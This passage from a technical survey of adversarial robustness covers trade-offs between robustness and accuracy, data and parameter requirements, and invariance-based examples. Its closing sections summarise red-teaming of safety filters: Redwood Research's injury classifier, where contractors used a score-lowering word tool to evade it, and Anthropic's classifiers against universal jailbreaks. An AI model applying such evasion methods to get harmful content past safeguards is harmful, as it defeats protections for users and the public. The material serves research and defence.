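| Ordinary | (0, 0) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the altered example | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The trade-off in the second row is real, since the robust error falls while the standard error rises, but the third row shows that it was avoidable.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for every problem of the same kind, robust self-training never leads to a higher standard error than ordinary training. They also prove that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes a linear model, training values without noise, unlimited unlabelled inputs, and an attacker whose changes to an input never change the correct value. It doesn't cover neural networks or classification.

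For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was originally taken. With these images, robust self-training raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%, compared with adversarial training on the labelled images alone. Ordinary training on the labelled images reached a standard accuracy of 95.2%, so the loss appears to have shrunk from 7.9 points to 3.4. But the extra images also help networks that nobody trains for robustness. Self-training without attacks reached 96.4%, which leaves a loss of 4.6 points when both networks have the same data. Robust self-training therefore removed a little over 40% of the loss, rather than all of it as in the regression theorem. (Newer methods generate the extra images artificially.)

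The method also worked against attacks that rotate and shift images. Robust training alone did not reduce standard accuracy here, and the extra images raised standard accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### The price in examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many more examples robustness requires in a simple model. The model has two equally common classes, and each item has d features. Each feature is normally distributed around its mean for that class, with the same amount of noise in every feature. The means for one class are the negatives of the means for the other, and the developer doesn't know them.

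For example, imagine that each item has 10,000 features with means of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and that an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. Someone who knew the means could classify almost every item correctly, even under attack. A developer with only one labelled example can use its features as the weights of a linear classifier. This gives a standard accuracy of about 99.99%, because the noise in the 10,000 weights largely cancels out on new items. But the robust accuracy is almost zero, because the attacker knows the weights, including their noise, and can push every feature in the harmful direction. Averaging ten labelled examples makes the weights much less noisy and raises robust accuracy to about 99%.

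In general, Schmidt and colleagues choose the noise so that one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. They prove that the number n needed for a similarly low robust error satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where ε is the attacker's limit and c and c′ are constants. (The upper limit applies to attacks that are neither very small nor larger than a quarter of a typical class mean.) Below the lower limit, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half. This holds for any kind of model, so a better network design can't get around it. For a fixed attack size, the extra need for data grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

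The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than an ordinary classifier. Most pixels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are nearly black or nearly white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. This helps explain why defences that work on handwritten digits often work less well on photographs.

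Carmon and colleagues prove that, in the model with normally distributed features, all the additional examples can be unlabelled, so robustness requires the same number of labels as ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor. But if only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task, the developer needs about twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. In experiments on SVHN, using the true labels of 531,000 extra images instead of a network's guesses improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

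### The price in parameters

Robustness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. A model with a small constant can't change its answer abruptly. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d features each, they prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

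Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the number of features d, takes about nd. With 60,000 examples and 100 features, a smooth fit takes about 6 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The law rests on these assumptions:

- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.
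- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens with normally distributed data in many dimensions.
- The labels contain some random noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than this noise should allow.

The proof compares the probability that a single function fits the data well with the number of functions available. Isoperimetry limits the probability that a smooth function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels to at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which is equivalent to the law.

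Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. The number of pixels overstates d, because images vary in far fewer independent ways. For MNIST, they estimate that a robust network needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict a need for 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming that d is in the thousands. Robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's d, which would lower the requirement to some 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. Developers can't use the law to decide how large a network to build until someone finds a reliable way to measure d.

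The required number of parameters also depends on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that, for more general distributions, a number proportional to n, rather than nd, may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the law to the losses that classifiers commonly minimise. Every version of the law gives a minimum network size for fitting the training data smoothly, but none guarantees that a larger network will be robust on new images. Bubeck and Sellke also note that developers could avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise.

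### Nakkiran's argument about simplicity

A model can also be too simple to be robust, which is a separate problem from fitting a particular training set. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust, and suggests that they have to be more complex than ordinary ones. A trade-off would then appear whenever developers search only among models that are too simple.

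In his first example, the class is +1 or −1, and each of many features equals the class with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, the sum for an item of class +1 is 800 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the sign of the sum is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by just under 0.5 can shift the sum by almost 20,000 and reverse its sign. Every linear classifier has a substantial robust error here. Using fewer features makes a linear classifier less fragile but also less accurate, so there is a trade-off among linear classifiers. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack and removes the trade-off.

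In that example, the robust classifier is only slightly more complex than the ordinary one, but Nakkiran's second example shows that the difference can be enormous. Each item contains a string of bits and one small feature that gives the class directly. The class also follows from the bits, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the small feature. If an attacker erases that feature, a classifier has to compute the function, and no reasonably fast program does much better than guessing. Prach and Lampert's task has almost the same structure, but their result is about how many examples a developer needs to learn the rule, while Nakkiran's holds even if the developer already knows it.

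Nakkiran concedes that such hard functions are unlikely to occur in nature. Raghunathan and colleagues also object that a lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the results on CIFAR-10, because large networks can fit all their training images under attack. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but a network that is robust around 50,000 training images may still be too simple to be robust around all the images it could be given in use.

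A network may also have enough capacity and not use it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes an experiment in which three networks of different sizes were trained on an artificial two-class task by ordinary methods. All three learned boundaries that were simpler than robustness required and passed too close to the data. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example was much more robust. In this case, the networks' lack of robustness came from the training method's bias toward simple boundaries.

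### What unlimited flexibility guarantees

Morris and colleagues go to the opposite extreme from Nakkiran's linear classifiers and allow any classifier. They find that robust training can move the boundary between two classes by at most an amount proportional to ε if the boundary is smooth, or to √ε if it has corners. This limit does not require the classes to be separated, but the difference between their densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Otherwise, both classes could be almost equally likely across a wide region, and even a weak attack could move the boundary a long way.

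The main advance is in how the limit depends on the number of features, d. An earlier result by two of the same researchers gave a distance proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 images and an attack of 8 brightness levels, that factor is 0.999, so the earlier result guaranteed practically nothing. The new factors are 0.031 and 0.18. Morris and colleagues give examples suggesting that the new rates can't be improved.

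But each factor is multiplied by a constant that, in the smooth case, is proportional to d. For CIFAR-10, d times ε is about 96 when the full brightness range is scaled to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the theorem restricts the boundary only for attacks much weaker than 8 brightness levels.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for limited data, which holds with high probability when the number of examples is at least about 1/ε^(3d), and sometimes with fewer. With d = 2 features and ε = 0.1, that is a million examples. For CIFAR-10 images with an ε of 8 brightness levels, the number has almost 14,000 digits. The guarantee has to cover every distribution that meets the conditions, and photographs may be much easier to learn than the worst of these.

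## The view that zero failures is the wrong target

The third view is based on cases where an allowed change to the input also changes the correct answer, a possibility the first two views exclude. If an allowed change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that never changes its answer is sometimes wrong, and training it to remove its last "failures" makes it worse.

Suppose, for example, that 80 items of class A are spread evenly along a line between 0 and 5, and 20 items of class B between 5 and 10. An attacker can move any item by up to 1. A perfect judge gives the true class for each item's final position, so it makes no mistakes. But the robust error compares each answer with the item's original label, so the judge "fails" on all items between 4 and 6, because the attacker can move them across the boundary at 5. These are 16 items of class A and 4 of class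 B, which leaves a robust accuracy of 80%.

A less accurate judge can score higher on robust accuracy. If it puts the boundary at 6, the attacker can't move any A item across, and only the 8 B items between 5 and 7 count as failures. Robust accuracy rises to 92%, although the judge now misclassifies the 4 B items between 5 and 6 even without an attack. This trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from the definition of robust error, not from limited data or fragile features.

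### Two ways of being wrong

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish between oversensitivity, where a classifier changes its answer although the correct answer has not changed, and excessive invariance, where it keeps its answer although the correct answer has changed. The usual robustness tests measure only oversensitivity.

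Excessive invariance can be severe even after ordinary training. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can also run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and determines the class from only the first 10 for handwritten digits, or the first 1,000 for ImageNet photographs. They joined these first numbers from one image to the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based search found similar images for a standard network.

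In another experiment, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed its class. The networks classified all the training images correctly. On test images without the extra pixel, a standard network got 73.8% wrong and the reversible network 57.1%. The networks could minimise the loss using the pixel alone, so training did little to make them use the digit's shape. A modified loss, which penalises class information left in the unused numbers, reduced the reversible network's error to 34.7%.

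Robust training can add to this problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. No attacker can change its answer, but it is useless. A more realistic example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, the step that greatly reduces the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits. Rounding erases an attacker's small changes, but also faint strokes that people can see. An image that people read as a 4 can become identical to one they read as a 1.

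Choosing the attacker's limit more carefully doesn't fully solve this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label. A classifier that is robust only to smaller changes may still be fooled by larger ones that don't affect the correct label, while a classifier that is robust to larger changes keeps its answer even when the correct label changes.

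The dilemma would disappear if every harmless change were smaller than every meaningful one under some measure of distance. But anyone with such a measure could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example per class, by giving each new image the label of the closest example. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

### Robust classifiers that miss real changes

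Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers overlook changes that people notice. For each of 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST test set, a program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to look more like the match, within a fixed limit. One version changed a few pixels (a median of 25 in successful cases) by any amount. Two others changed every pixel, one by up to 0.3 of the brightness range and the other by up to 0.4.

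Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The researchers also checked how often networks gave the new label to the images people relabelled.

| Allowed change | Altered images that people relabelled | Ordinary network agrees with people | A network built to withstand such changes agrees with people |
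|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 38% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

The ordinary network did badly, but the robust ones did much worse. The last two rows rest on only a few dozen relabelled images each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern is more reliable because it also appeared in a series of adversarially trained networks, which agreed with people about the altered images less often as the limit used in training increased. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. Tsipras and colleagues found that training at 0.1 did not lower standard accuracy on these digits, so a network can get worse in this way without any drop in standard accuracy.

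Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the problem stays hidden because the digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and cleaned. In such a tidy dataset, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and an attacker can't easily change that number, but it has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. A classifier that relies on it does well on the test set, even under attack, but fails when someone redraws the digit.

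Even a correct mathematical proof doesn't prevent this, because it can guarantee the original label for altered images that now show a different digit. Other researchers had built a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make it give up the correct label. On the 100 digits that the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On another 50 digits, which one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

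Better training may reduce the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of mistake after training on both kinds of altered image together. It also reports that an earlier program for generating such images gave them incorrect labels, so people labeled them instead. The error doesn't affect the table above, which also relies on people's labels, but it suggests that this remedy needs a lot of human work.

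Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are also far larger than the 8 brightness levels (0.03 of the range) that researchers usually allow for photographs. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that slightly moving a few CIFAR-10 training images can make a network excessively invariant around them. This shows that small changes can affect what a network ignores, but not that they alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25 levels can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 16 levels can make a photograph of a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Neither result shows what changes of 8 levels do to what people see.

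### Letting the answer change with the truth

If the definition of robust error favours wrong answers, one remedy is to change it. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) write the definition in terms of probabilities in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each class for input x, q(y|x) the model's estimate, and x′ any input the attacker can reach from x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

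usual robust error = E [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

self-consistent robust error = E [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

The second formula differs only in that it uses the truth at the altered input, so a model that matches the truth everywhere now has an error of zero. Applying the same idea to the points on a line gives the perfect judge a score of 100%. The judge with its boundary at 6 scores only 76%, because the attacker can move 24 of the 100 items into the stretch where that judge is wrong.

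Nobody can compute the new error for photographs, because the truth at x′ is unknown. But Pang and colleagues show how it relates to the usual one. If a true distance replaces the KL divergence in both formulas, then

| usual error − C | ≤ self-consistent error ≤ usual error + C

Here C is the largest distance between the truth at x and the truth at any x′, averaged over all inputs x. It depends on the data and the attacker's limit but not on the model. Both inequalities follow from the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

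The self-consistent error can therefore be zero only if the usual error equals C. Pushing the usual error below C makes the model's answers change more slowly than the truth does. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, the self-consistent error fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, then began to rise while the usual error continued to fall below C. Pang and colleagues suggest this may explain why long adversarial training often makes networks less robust on new images.

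Pang and colleagues' theory also led them to replace the KL divergence with a squared difference in training. With a million generated images added to CIFAR-10, this change raised a network's standard accuracy from 85.97% to 88.61%, while robust accuracy barely changed (from 60.73% to 61.04%). However, the new loss still uses the original image's label, so the target doesn't change when a perturbation changes the correct answer. Part of the gain came from giving robustness less weight in the loss. Halving that weight raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

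A new definition can also remove the trade-off on paper without stopping the attacker. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a modified definition under which accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Much depends on which class counts as correct after an attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, the attacker gives an item of class +1 the weak features of a −1 item. In ordinary data, an item with those features would almost certainly belong to class −1, so the self-consistent error would not count the answer −1 as a mistake. But the altered item still belongs to class +1, just as a spam message with harmless words added is still spam. The new definition is convincing only when the attack changes the class the input really belongs to.

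For their tests, Pang and colleagues assume that this never happens within the allowed range, so their robust accuracies still use the original labels.

### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues found that this assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 photographs, even at 8 brightness levels. They had originally asked whether larger networks and more data could solve the benchmark.

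Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. For a network with N parameters and D training images, the main one is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

For images of perfect quality, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Lower-quality images raise E, which is 0.56 for one of the best generators.

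According to the formulas, the previous best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size was about one percentage point more robust. The largest run used 366 million parameters and 500 million images, some of them repeated, and reached the 73.71% robust accuracy reported earlier, about 3 points above the previous record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first for CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench ranking.

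To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48, the lowest that the formula allows, corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. This is the predicted ceiling near 90%.

Progress towards it would be extremely slow. Training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, and the largest run used a little over 10²¹. With perfect images and the best balance between N and D, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 86% for 10²⁵ operations and 89% for 10³⁰. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. By the formula, that network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of small photographs.

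The ceiling is less certain than the slow progress. A second formula that also accounts for image quality gives E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The line that converts loss to accuracy comes from networks that never got much above 74%, so the ceiling relies on extending it some 15 points beyond the data. The minimum loss can also be positive without any errors. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 60% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, but its answer is right. The formulas describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method might have a smaller E.

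### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues also studied people and estimated their accuracy under attack at 90.46%, which they take as support for the predicted ceiling because it is close to it. They conclude that neither people nor networks can do much better, because the attack produces invalid images, which no longer show the class in their label.

The three team members who classified the network's 2,629 failures rated their confidence as low or high. They also classified the original images. GPT-4, which can process images, served as a fourth judge and classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges recognised its class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest did not clearly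 show anything.

The often-quoted figure of about 10% invalid images is too high by this count, since 727 is 7.3% of the 10,000 test images. The 10% is the average error of the three people, and some of that error is unrelated to the attack. They were right on about 64% of the attacked images, some 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, so they must have misclassified between 11% and 15% of the originals. That error rate accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points in their overall error, so the close match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker support for the ceiling than it appears.

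Later evidence that changes of 8 brightness levels can mislead people is weak, because it comes from only two images and people chose from a short list of possible classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience shown the two attacked images chose the same wrong answers as the model. One image was a house that the attack had changed to look like a road.

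It is not good evidence of robustness either when attacks on a defence change images in ways that people can interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence that combines a network's outputs for an image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced such changes, and its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks reduced that to 11%.

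Other attacks fool networks but leave the correct answer clear to people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with geometric patterns laid over them. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level of difficulty, even though the researchers chose a pattern that was among the most effective against some networks. Almost never failing against attacks like this is still a sensible goal.

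### How much of the gap invalid images explain

In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 28% of the best network's failures were on invalid images. The other 1,902 were on images that people could still read, so the network still fails on about one valid image in five. Its standard accuracy was 20 points higher than its robust accuracy, and invalid images can explain at most 7.3 of those points. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as limited data, the training method or features that an attacker can reverse.

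Invalid images will probably matter more as networks improve, because an attacker who can't fool a network with meaningless changes has to change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that targeted a robust network misled people more easily. They also found early signs that the attacks used in training can produce invalid images, including a horse that people might take for a dog. Training a network to call that image a horse teaches it to ignore a difference that people can see.

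The study also suggests roughly where pursuing a perfect score becomes harmful. About 280 of the 10,000 attacked images misled most of the people in the same way as the network. A classifier can get credit for these images only by giving an answer that most people would call wrong. If the judgement of three people is representative, robust accuracy above about 97% on this benchmark would be a sign of excessive invariance. The best networks are more than 20 points below that level, so almost all the progress they could still make would be real.

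## The view that near-zero failure can be reached by rejecting more inputs

A filter has an easier task than an image classifier, which has to name a class for every photograph, even an unclear one. The filter only has to decide whether an item is safe enough to let through, and if it may reject many safe items, it can let through almost none of the harmful ones. Supporters of this view argue that a developer can make a system more reliable by accepting more false alarms, without making it noticeably worse at its main task.

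Most filters give each item a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that it is harmful, and reject items that score above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that letting a harmful item through does harm M, and rejecting a harmless one does harm F. For an item with score s, the expected harm is s·M if the filter accepts it and (1 − s)·F if the filter rejects it. Rejecting is therefore better when

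s > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.01. A threshold of 0.0018 is right only if a miss is about 555 times as bad. This calculation assumes the scores are accurate probabilities, but attackers try to make them inaccurate.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested this approach with a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth without introducing any new physical injury (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. The researchers assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe in any single example during training, but that checking every output once the system is in use would be too slow or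 expensive.

The system's generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, proposed a sentence. A smaller model, the filter, then estimated the probability that the sentence described or implied a new injury or the worsening of an existing one. If the probability was above a threshold, the generator proposed another sentence. After 100 rejections, the system returned nothing.

The researchers trained the filter on 166,210 snippets (each a prompt with its added sentence), about 10% of them injurious. Labellers could answer "unsure", and the researchers treated those snippets as injurious to make the filter more cautious.

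### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the filter's score. They could submit a snippet if they considered it injurious and it scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.

For the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that the filter already caught, which left 12,514 new examples. People had to label each one, because only 21% still involved an injury. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the project's leader told Filan that any program able to do this labeling would have made a better filter.

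In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The round added 4,904 examples. Contractors could write any final sentence, including ones the generator would hardly ever propose, because a future model might deliberately search for a sentence that gets past its filter.

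To compare the rounds, the researchers trained four filters, one without adversarial examples and one with the examples collected up to each round. All four used the same number of training snippets, so adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones.

### What a very low threshold achieved

The researchers chose the strictest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories. Contractors compared pairs of sentences for the same prompt and picked the better one, with ties counting as half a win. If filtering did no damage, the filtered generator would win 50% of comparisons against the unfiltered one. For each filter, the researchers used the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the win rate was above 48%. These thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021.

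They then tested the filters on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and compared story quality on another 5,000 prompts.

| Filter | Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | False alarm rate | Comparisons won by the filtered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
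| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The last filter is right about 76% of the time on random snippets, while a filter that accepted everything would be right 97.6% of the time. Users hardly notice the false alarms, because the generator can produce another sentence. The quality test had a margin of error of about 0.7 points, and the results for three of the four filters were compatible with no loss of quality.

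An earlier version of the paper, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), also titled *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, reports in its abstract that filtering reduced the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure for the filter without adversarial training:

- The test set had 100,033 − 2,447 = 97,586 harmless snippets.
- The filter accepted 74.5% of them, or about 72,700.
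- It also accepted 2 injurious snippets.
- The share of injurious snippets among those accepted was therefore 2 / 72,704, or about 0.003%.

A test on random snippets counts every prompt equally, but the working system draws more sentences for some prompts than for others. If the filter accepts only one in 20 sentences for a violent scene, the system will draw about 20 times, and each draw is another chance to accept an injury by mistake. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each snippet by one divided by the share of sentences that the filter accepted for its prompt. The published rate after this correction was 3.0 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.0. Even that interval is probably too narrow because there were so few misses.

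The filter's failure rate was already low before any adversarial training, so the low rate came from the threshold. The last filter had an estimated failure rate of 0.002%, but each filter had only two or three misses, which is too few to distinguish their failure rates.

The repeated draws also explain why the system rejected 50% to 60% of proposed sentences, although the filters rejected only about a quarter of random snippets. For example, if a filter rejects 20% of sentences for 95% of prompts and 95% of sentences for the other 5%, it rejects about 24% of random snippets. But the difficult prompts need an average of 20 draws each and the others only 1.25, so the system makes about 2.2 draws per accepted sentence and rejects 54% of proposed sentences. At the rejection rates Redwood Research observed, generation took 2 to 2.5 times as many draws as it would without a filter.

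The small loss of quality came entirely from the quarter or so of comparisons in which the filter would have rejected the unfiltered sentence. In the rest, the filter would have accepted both sentences, so it made no difference and the researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone. The loss was small even in the cases where the filter mattered, since the last filter's system won just under 48% of those comparisons.

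### How much harder attacks became

Adversarial training made the filter harder to attack. The average time contractors needed to find a successful attack rose from 13 minutes for the original filter to 26 for the last one when they used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. The last filter also caught most of the attacks designed against earlier filters. Attacks designed against the last filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

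The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each filter, without knowing which filter each attack had got past, and gave lower ratings to attacks on the later filters. The worst example against the original filter mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst against the last filter only implied that a character's father had died.

However, 26 minutes is very little time. In its first report on the project, Redwood Research calculated that finding one failure of the original filter by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one in the same filter for about $8.

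A reader pointed out in the comments that the tool accounts for only a small part of that thousandfold difference. Contractors took 20 minutes without it and 13 with it, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately instead of sampling at random. Another reader objected that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, but the attacker's effort had only doubled. A member of the team replied that they had made more progress on attack than on defence.

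### What the researchers took back

Four months after the first report, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) withdrew its optimistic tone in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. They still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

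Glaring failures also remained. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a member of the team found a snippet in which a man in a peaceful garden scene dies instantly when his eyes explode. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, well below the threshold. The rest of the sentence was a string of odd phrases, chosen word by word to lower the score.

The team also found that the filter had learned little from the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks in the validation set as harmless, although people had labelled most such attacks injurious. The filter was small, and about 6,000 hand-written or tool-assisted examples were not enough to teach it. Any benefit from adversarial training must have come from much smaller changes in the filter's scores, which mattered only because the threshold used in practice was so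 low.

Those changes may not mean that the filter got better at recognising injuries. The team suspected that it had become more likely to reject text with signs of the attacks, such as phrasing typical of the contractors and the tool. Contractors would then need longer to succeed with their usual methods, but a different kind of attack would work as well as before. Members of the team used other strategies and found more severe failures than the contractors had.

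In the retrospective, dmz blames several choices in the training process. Contractors had to lower the filter's score as far as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, and the filter never trained on glaring ones. The team updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The task also required a lot of understanding, since almost any event in a story can imply an injury. dmz takes the project as evidence that adversarial training doesn't easily produce robustness when the attacker can write anything, but for these reasons doesn't regard it as proof that the method fails.

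### Filters on chat models

Filters can also protect public chat models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for Claude, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, that check conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. One filter checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it at any point. Claude is also trained to refuse requests for such help.

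Anthropic trained the filters on artificial conversations. A "constitution" lists forbidden topics, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. Language models wrote requests and answers for both lists, and a program then translated, paraphrased and disguised them to imitate attacks. The permitted list improves robustness as well as helping harmless users. Without it, the filters caught far fewer attacks at the same false alarm rate, because they couldn't distinguish harmless chemistry from the forbidden kind.

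The researchers tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. This is a weaker goal than high-stakes reliability, because an occasional leak does not count as a failure. They reason that building a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert needs help with most of them. They illustrate this with a hypothetical 50-step process in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, the average success rate per step is 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. These numbers are not an estimate of actual risk, because real steps are not independent and people can ask again after a mistake.

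Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. It invited 405 people to attack the system for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody found a single method that got the system to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let some text through after the filter had raised an alarm. However, the prototype was so strict that it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

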